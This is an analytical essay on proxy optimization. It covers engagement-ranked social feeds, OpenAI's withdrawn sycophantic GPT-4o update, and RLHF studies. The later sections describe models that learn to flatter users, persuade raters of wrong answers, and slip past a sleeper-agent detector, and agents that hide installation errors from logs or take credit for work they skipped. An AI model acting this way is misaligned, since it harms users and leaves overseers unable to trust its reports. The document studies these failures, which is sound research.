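The paper applies its model to a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality (described as "meaningful interactions"), content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each attribute, which totals 20. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, which totals 14.1. Adding meaningful interactions to the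 objective, roughly as Facebook did, makes it a better proxy for true value but does not make it safe to optimize indefinitely.

Their main theorem is stronger. Under certain conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes true value below any given level. The first condition is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or very bad (formally, the set of feasible states above any given value is compact). The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns to every attribute, with a few technical assumptions, satisfy the first condition.

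In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition picks out the wrong cases. It can hold even when optimization leaves people better off, because the omitted attribute cannot fall very far. It also does not hold whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can still do harm in such a world. Neth suggests two replacements.

*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and any feasible world where that attribute fell to its minimum would be worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they are today.

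Both conditions hold in the square-root example. The best split is 5 and 5, and the highest value possible without y is 3.16, which is less than the initial 4. But if half the attention had been wasted at the start, so that x was 1 and y was 4, the initial value would have been 3. Raising x to 10, which leaves y at 0, would still give 3.16, but this would now be an improvement on the start, though still short of the best outcome. So whether a proxy has done net harm depends on how good things were before, and people disagree about that in the case of social media.

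The theorems concern the long run and don't specify when the turning point comes, but experiments with language models have shown a similar rise and fall. In an early measurement, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized against a *reward model*, which scores outputs in place of human judges. They used a separate, fixed model as the standard of true quality, and saw true quality peak and decline while the proxy score kept rising. The people running a news feed have no such separate standard. Neth cites later attempts at a remedy, including Coste and colleagues (2023), who combined several reward models, and Karwowski and colleagues (2024), who suggested stopping the optimization early. But several proxies can all miss the same aspect of quality, and stopping early requires some idea of when to stop.

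### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together under Goodhart's name.

*Regressional* failure happens because a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the posts with the highest scores also favors posts with high noise. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a post that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it is fairly mild because the chosen posts are still better on average than the rest, though less good than their scores.

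*Extremal* failure happens when optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In the square-root example, value rises with x until the even split and falls afterwards. Facebook's surveys had a similar weakness because people described the interactions they valued before the new ranking had changed their feeds.

*Causal* failure comes from changing the proxy in a way that bypasses whatever made it informative. People comment on their close friends' posts, so a comment is some evidence of closeness, but provoking more comments won't necessarily bring anyone closer.

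*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Publishers and political parties responded to MSI in much the same way.

All four mechanisms probably contributed at Facebook, but the evidence is strongest for the adversarial one, because some of the people involved described changing their posts. A pre-launch trial on a small share of users gives publishers almost no reason to adapt, so it can produce good results even if the full launch will go badly.

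### Rewarding the means

An objective can include the real goal and still go badly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that in some environments, giving slight credit for a step toward that goal is enough to cause this.

The example has an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of -1, and a goal with a large reward. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the AI takes 100 steps on average to get from the ordinary state to the stepping stone. It can then reach the goal in one step, and it returns to the ordinary state in one more. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

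Suppose the objective mistakenly awards 2 points at the stepping stone instead of deducting 1. An AI that keeps reaching the goal scores 102 points per round, or 1 per step, but an AI that stays on the stepping stone scores 2 per step. The best policy under this objective is to stay there forever, even though the AI's true score falls by 1 at every step.

This happens when the goal can be reached only rarely and it is easy to stay in a state that is promising but unrewarding. Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a program had to use a ladder to reach a key. It had learned its rewards from human feedback that gave credit for progress, and it stopped at the top rung. The researchers also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients normally practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and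 longer. An AI that earned credit for each short success might never move on to longer ones, and the record of any single session would look like sound treatment.

Comments on Facebook are arguably a means of this kind. People comment partly to keep up friendships, but an argument between strangers can produce comments indefinitely without sustaining any friendship. This is only an analogy, because Marklund and colleagues do not study feeds, and they prove their theorem only for the three-state example.

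### How much harm feeds have done

Facebook's documents are good evidence that staff saw a problem, but they are a poor guide to its size. Milli and colleagues tried to measure part of the problem directly in an audit of Twitter, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each one: the first ten that the engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

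The table shows the effect of engagement ranking compared with chronological order, in standard deviations of the ratings of chronological tweets.

| Participants' ratings | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
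| Wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The last two rows show how an average can hide a fault. A company that asked people only whether they liked what they saw would have found that its algorithm did slightly better than chronological order. Only by looking at political tweets separately would it have found that people liked the algorithm's selection of those less than the chronological one. Twitter had already found in internal experiments that engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform.

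Ranking by stated preference would not fully solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues simulated it, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What users say they want is also a proxy, and it can leave out exposure to people who disagree with them.

The audit covered about two weeks and recorded reactions to individual tweets, so it could not detect lasting changes in attitudes. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole.

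Experiments around the 2020 US election looked for lasting changes. Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and measured *affective polarization*, roughly how much people dislike the other political side. They found no significant effect over periods of up to three months. In a companion experiment on reshared posts, they also detected no effect on beliefs or opinions.

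These are the strongest results against the claim that feed ranking drives people apart, and they should lower estimates of how much a few months of ranking affects one user. They bear less on the change the Polish party described. If a party makes its posts nastier because of the ranking, users with either kind of feed will see the nastier posts, so comparing those users will miss the effect. Milli and colleagues make the same general point about experiments that leave out how ranking changes what people produce.

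A 2025 experiment published in *Science* did find a shift in attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Showing people more or less content that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes moved their feelings towards the other party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. This need not conflict with the 2020 results, because chronological order changes many things about a feed at once, while this experiment changed exposure to one kind of post. The effect is small, and ten days is too short to show whether it lasts.

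Some evidence also suggests that a better feed need not drive users away. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment that compared engagement-based and chronological ranking with an algorithm that gave less prominence to toxic posts and extremely frequent posters. The researchers analyzed about 20 million posts over two months and found that diversifying feeds reduced exposure to toxic content while people continued to enjoy the platform.

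It is fairly well established that Twitter's engagement ranking favored angrier political posts than its users wanted. Lasting damage to society is much harder to demonstrate, so an overseer who required proof of it before acting would probably not have acted yet.

### Why a slow decline rarely leads to a stop

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell include an off switch in their model. At regular intervals, the human looks at the state of the world and then lets the AI continue, changes its objective or switches it off. If the AI might destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. If it sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its measured gains require, the human can do better by having it work on whatever matters most at the moment and intervening before further losses outweigh further gains. In the square-root example, the human would let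 it raise x to 5 and then stop it.

But this human can see y. An overseer who sees only x has no reason to stop at 5, because x is still rising.

Neth considers a less demanding rule, which is to pursue the best available proxy and stop if things seem to be getting worse overall. The overseer need not measure every attribute, but she still has to know whether true value is falling. Neth grants that this is hard when effects are delayed or other events might be responsible. Stone's reply on behalf of Facebook, that partisan divisions were growing anyway, illustrates this difficulty. He was right that they were, and the same could be said of almost any gradual social decline.

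She also needs something to compare the present with. Facebook had already optimized its 2017 feed, and the company believed that feed encouraged too much passive viewing. Even a chronological feed, which looks more neutral, is shaped by the algorithm over time. Milli and colleagues point out that people choose whom to follow partly from what the algorithm has shown them, and that writers may learn to produce what it rewards. After some years, comparing the current feed with a chronological one therefore misses part of the algorithm's effect.

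Without a fixed baseline, people tend to compare this month with last month. Suppose the quality of a feed falls by 0.5% a month, and the company investigates only when it falls by more than 2% in a month. After three years, quality is down by about 17% and the company has never investigated. If it had compared each month with the launch, the same 2% rule would have triggered an investigation in the fifth month, but only if somebody had measured quality at launch, before anyone had complained.

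Even to an overseer who suspects the problem, fixing it will look like a failure. Returning from the third row of the square-root table to the second raises true value by 12% but lowers the score on the company's dashboard from 9 to 5, a fall of 44%. A rule against any change that materially lowers the metric would block the repair.

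## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, approved on good test results and withdrawn within days

Facebook took years to correct a ranking, although its own surveys had shown problems with it within months. OpenAI, which develops the chatbot ChatGPT, was much quicker to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, doing so within days. The fault was *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Yet the update had done well in tests before its release, and the users who tried it had liked it.

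The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the week of the withdrawal. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later described the decision as seen from inside the company, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

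### How a reward for approval becomes a reward for flattery

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

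An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary signal rates the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Users give a thumbs-up to 50% of frank answers and 80% of flattering ones. If user feedback has weight w in the total reward, the two answers earn

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

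flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w

Flattery earns more once w is above 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.15.

| Changes made | Weight of user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| One | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A team that tested each change separately would find that the frank answer still won every time. The team wants answers that users like, and nobody in the example wants flattery, but a thumbs-up does not record whether Alice liked an answer because it helped her or because it praised her. She also clicks soon after reading, long before she can find out whether the plan was any good.

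Anthropic research released in 2023 had already found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to get a good rating, according to El País' *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón*.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. A version that staff called HH clearly won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. HH also did well in most offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions.

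None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Anthropic, by contrast, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

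Because flattery tends to raise approval, a good A/B test result was slight evidence for sycophancy rather than against it. Suppose 5% of candidate models are sycophantic, and 97% of those do well with users, compared with 90% of sound candidates. By Bayes' rule, a good result raises the chance of sycophancy from 5% to 5.4%. Choosing the most popular of several candidates favors flattery further. OpenAI used user approval to train the model, choose among versions and justify the launch, so the good test result was hardly an independent check on the training.

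The company had a more independent check. Before each launch, experienced staff talk with the new model in sessions they call "vibe checks." Some reported that HH felt slightly off.

The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too prone to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally objecting. In both accounts, people who read the model's answers noticed something that the scores did not show.

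OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results because of testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong call. The decision is easier to criticize in hindsight. Testers' unease is strong evidence of a problem only if they are seldom uneasy about sound models, and neither account reports how often they are.

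The fault became obvious almost at once:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update.
- On Friday 25 April, it completed the release, and chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality."
- By Sunday 27 April, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as they expected. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's message.
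- On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Some users complained immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, including answers that fueled anger or encouraged impulsive actions.

These complaints do not necessarily contradict the A/B test. The test averaged the reactions of a small group, while the launch abruptly changed the model for everyone, including people ready to try silly questions on it and complain in public. Their complaints can alert a company even if the average user is content.

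### Why the average user does not complain

Experiments on advice about personal conflicts suggest that the average user may well be content with sycophantic advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants.

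The researchers first measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Humans did so in 39% of their responses to general requests for advice. The models did so 48% more often, which appears to mean 48 percentage points. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung trash on a tree because a park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and criticized the park.

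The GPT-4o version in this comparison dated from November 2024, so ChatGPT's flattery did not begin with the April update.

The three experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's conduct as justified for one group and unjustified for the other.

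The table shows the estimated effect of the endorsing version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' ratings | Scenario, varied tone (804 people) | Scenario, varied source (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
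| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair meant being ready to apologize, improve the situation or change one's own behavior. It fell by 10% in the live chat and by 28% and 21% in the two scenario experiments. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

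People also trusted the endorsing version more, and many did not recognize it as flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described it as objective, fair or honest, at about the same rate as the critical version. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not measurably reduce its influence on their judgment.

A user in this position has little reason to press thumbs-down. The other person in the quarrel might object, but usually doesn't see the conversation.

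The design probably makes sycophancy look more harmful than a comparison with an ordinary balanced answer would. The comparison model's replies criticized what participants had done, so part of the gap may come from people's dislike of criticism and from pressure to apologize. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as endorsement. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. All participants were in the United States, and the main outcomes were stated intentions after a single session. The preference for the endorsing version was consistent across the experiments but moderate, and it does not show that people would prefer unlimited flattery.

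### Whether the off switch worked

The episode can be read as a success for human oversight. Within about five days of the first release, the company had received complaints, staff had recognized the fault, and managers had successfully withdrawn the update. OpenAI also published an explanation of what had gone wrong. The software developer Willison (2025) found its first post thin but likened the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. No test catches everything, and some mistakes at launch are tolerable when a product's maker can restore an earlier version in a day.

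The other reading is that oversight succeeded because the fault was so conspicuous. HH did well in the tests, so a model with a milder form of the fault would probably have done well too, without drawing public ridicule.

The version OpenAI restored is good evidence for this second reading. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back to a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people returned to a model with a milder form of the fault, and OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August.

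This was partly a trade-off and partly a failure to recognize the harm. OpenAI's leaders knew by then that GG flattered people, but not how much harm this did. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

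Some users came to harm. In May 2025, after the rollback, a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery with implications for world security. El País reports that ChatGPT produced new arguments for the story whenever he doubted it, and that the story began to lose credibility when he checked it with Gemini, Google's chatbot. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

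Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis anyway, so these cases do not show how often sycophancy caused one. They still show why approval ratings are a poor way to look for such harm. After releasing GPT-5 in August, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. Even if the model made all seven worse, the average rating would barely change, and some of them might give the model a thumbs-up.

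The part of sycophancy people notice may also differ from the part that affects their judgment. Users ridiculed the extravagant praise in HH, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments a machine-like endorsement influenced people's judgment about as much as a warm one. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes October 2026 research that found separate internal representations of flattery and compliant agreement in the models it examined. The researchers could strengthen or weaken either one without much effect on the other. If a company removed only the gushing tone, complaints might well stop even though the unwarranted agreement could remain.

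The first reading is right that OpenAI could stop a fault once it took the fault seriously. The second reading is more convincing for milder sycophancy, because OpenAI knowingly left some of it in place for months.

### New release checks and later measurements

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would try some updates first with volunteers willing to give direct feedback, and would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. In its first post, the company had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback.

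The promise about qualitative evidence may matter most. A sycophancy test can catch the fault OpenAI now knows about, but catching a different unmeasured fault would again depend on testers who sense that something is wrong and managers who listen to them.

The commercial pressure to please users continued. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Customers can now choose a "friendly" personality for the chatbot.

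Emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process in 2025, but OpenAI has since added it to its published safety testing for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra does better on this measure than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test uses deliberately difficult cases, so the score does not show how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

In a study reported in 2026, researchers at the technical university THWS in Germany wrote 192 prompts in which a user describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behavior, justifies it and asks whether it is right. BNT News' *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* reports that chatbots objected in nine out of ten cases, though some agreed with the user in morally gray areas, such as white lies to a partner. Models did much worse on the Reddit cases, where they sided 51%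 of the time with people the community had judged to be in the wrong. But the gap is poor evidence of progress in current models, because the models in the THWS test were at least a year old and each prompt received only one reply. The gap may mostly reflect that many of the THWS prompts described plainly bad behavior.

Conversations where the user argues back are a harder test. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* cites a report by UNESCO and University College London, which found that many models recall facts about climate change well but quickly abandon them when users push back. In the reporter's informal trial, ChatGPT largely kept to the scientific consensus, though it apologized for being "too defensive" after the reporter complained and threatened to leave.

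The large AI companies now measure sycophancy themselves. BNT News reports that in Google's tests, even the newest Gemini model falls short of the score Google set for a well-balanced system.

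## Training on human approval and answers that persuade without being right

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a widely used method that trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Besides learning to win approval through flattery, a model trained this way can learn to make its wrong answers more convincing. It can learn this even from raters who don't want to be flattered and are paid more for judging correctly.

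### How RLHF turns a rater's belief into a reward

RLHF starts with a model that already writes passable answers. It then has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of the model's answers, or rate answers one at a time.
2. Engineers train a reward model to predict those judgments, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.
3. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI also used on GPT-4o, then steers the model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

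To turn choices into scores, researchers commonly assume that a rater picks the better answer more reliably when the difference in quality is larger. If answers A and B are worth G(A) and G(B), she prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

where β measures how consistent she is. If β is 1 and A is worth 1 more than B, she picks A about 73% of the time. With enough comparisons, engineers can work backwards from her choices to the difference in value.

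This recovers the true difference only if Alice knows how good the answers are. Suppose she believes a wrong answer because it comes with a persuasive argument. Her choice goes into the data as evidence that the answer is good, and none of the three steps checks whether it is. The reward model learns what raters believe about an answer, which is a proxy for whether the answer is right.

The model may then learn to exploit quirks of the reward model that people don't share. For example, a summarizer trained to maximize word overlap with reference summaries produced barely readable text. People notice this kind of failure quickly and reject the output. But the model may instead learn to exploit weaknesses the reward model has copied from people. Then the raters approve too, and so may the developers when they check a few examples by hand.

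### An experiment with reading questions and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF produces this second kind of failure. The result is early and the models were small, at about 7 billion parameters each, but the study compared human verdicts with the truth before and after training.

The researchers used two tasks where they could check correctness independently. In the first, the model answered questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. It chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, which had an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

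For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One was trained to imitate the judgments of people who had evaluated such arguments without a time limit. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two models. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts did with each other (0.63).

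The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the results. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more money for correct judgments.

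In the table, a *false positive* is a wrong output that a rater accepts as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, to keep the comparison fair.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
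| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The paper's summary says false positives rose 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points (65.1 minus 41.0, and 47.9 minus 29.6), and the rises in approval are presumably points as well. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often after training. With the task-specific reward, they ended up wrong more than half the time.

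Suppose half of all programs are correct and raters approve 80% of the correct ones, both before and after training. With the measured false-positive rates, overall approval rises from 55% to 64%, while the chance that an approved program is correct falls from 73% to 63%. A developer tracking human approval would see progress, even though the programs had not improved and approval had become weaker evidence of quality.

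The reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. When the team instead rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, correctness improved and false positives rose far less.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the inventions became more plausible after training, having sometimes been irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model supported one wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong choice, which could mislead a rater who went back to check. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the earlier model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other.

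The programs changed in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. Raters often looked first for lines likely to crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer of these. Its incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on running a few tests, and the model had learned to pass that kind of check.

In one case, a program written by the model before training on human approval passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, while one written by the trained model passed 32.6%. A rater recognized that the first program was wrong because its clear structure exposed a missing condition. The rater could not follow the second program, wrote three tests for it, saw it pass them all, and wrongly concluded that it was correct.

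This can happen without the model planning to mislead anyone. Training made high-scoring answers more common, and a wrong program that passes two easy tests scores as well as a correct one.

That may be why a method for detecting sabotage did not work here. Wen and colleagues adapted a technique that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a *sleeper agent*, a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On programs from the model trained by RLHF, the technique did little better than guessing. An overseer who relied on it would have seen approval rise and received no warning from the detector.

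### Hurried raters, experts and larger panels

A fair objection is that the raters were rushed, since three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. This suggests that people can judge these questions well with enough time, and that a company that paid for that time would get better training data.

But giving people more time during training did not prevent the problem. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and false positives still rose by 24 points. (The model imitated those people imperfectly, so their own verdicts might not have had the same effect.) The programmers who judged the trained model had not become careless either. They spent slightly longer on its programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Even so, error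 rates rose for 90% of them.

Specialists might well do better. Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, and ten students are a small sample. But much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous users who may spend a minute on a comparison. Specialists also run short of time as tasks get longer, since someone who can check a 40-line program in ten minutes cannot check a week of an AI's work in an hour.

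Adding raters helps only while each one is right more often than not. Suppose three people judge a wrong answer independently and the majority decides. If each has a 41% chance of accepting it, the rate before RLHF, the majority accepts it 37% of the time. At 65.1%, the rate after RLHF, the majority accepts it 72% of the time. The panel would then accept wrong answers more often than a single rater, even though its agreement would look reassuring.

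### When an agent learns to hide an error

Raters in this experiment could in principle have checked everything. In other work they don't see everything that happened, the same partial observability that complicated the off-switch game. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches an AI in that situation.

In their model, the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened and judges the expected value under that belief. RLHF then favors the behavior that looks best to her on average, which need not be the behavior that is best. For any course of events, write G for its true value and G_obs for its value in the rater's estimation. Her two possible errors are

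overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

In *deceptive inflation*, an AI looks better to the rater than a reference AI and makes her overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the rater underestimates the AI less than she underestimates the reference, but the AI achieves less true value. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies if she spends her one hour a week with her adviser proving how much work she did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

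Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF favors a suboptimal AI over a truly optimal one, the favored AI must show at least one of these faults relative to the optimal one. The proof assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation.

Their main example is an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools, in this case a computer terminal, to carry out a task over many steps. It has to install drivers for an Nvidia chip and then CUDA, software that lets programs use the chip. The rater sees only a log file, and the agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of it.

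Suppose the drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10 more, but a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error. The CUDA installation works half the time. If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped early or hid a failure. Her suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure.

| Agent's behavior | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
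|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |

RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation, when the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure. She takes off 5 points for a failure shown in the log and would take off 6 for one she knew was hidden. Because she thinks it equally likely that nothing went wrong, she takes off only 3 on average when the log doesn't mention CUDA. In general, hiding a failure earns the agent a better score whenever her suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra harm from hiding it. Here r is 1, so the threshold is about 83%.

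The log of a failed installation shows working drivers and no errors, so an overseer who reads it has no reason to stop the agent.

### When an agent learns to show off

More suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can make an agent waste effort proving it has nothing to hide. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But at 90% suspicion, stopping looks like a hidden failure and appears to be worth −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging the likely failure is worth −2.5 and appears to be worth the same. Because this looks better than stopping, RLHF teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

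In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. The normal command writes to the log only if something goes wrong. A "verbose" option also records success, but in a long printout that the rater would rather not read. Compared with having only Python installed, adding NumPy is worth 5, a failure subtracts 1 and the long printout subtracts 1. The installation again works half the time. The rater's trust is the probability she assigns to NumPy having been installed successfully when the log does not mention it.

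| Agent's behavior | True value | Apparent value, 10% trust | Apparent value, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 0 | 0.5 | **4.5** |
| Installs NumPy, logs only errors | **2** | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy, prints everything | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.5 |

The agent learns to print everything if the rater is distrustful, and to skip the installation and take credit for it if the rater is trusting. With these numbers, no level of trust makes the quiet installation look best, because an agent that does nothing produces the same clean log without risking a visible failure.

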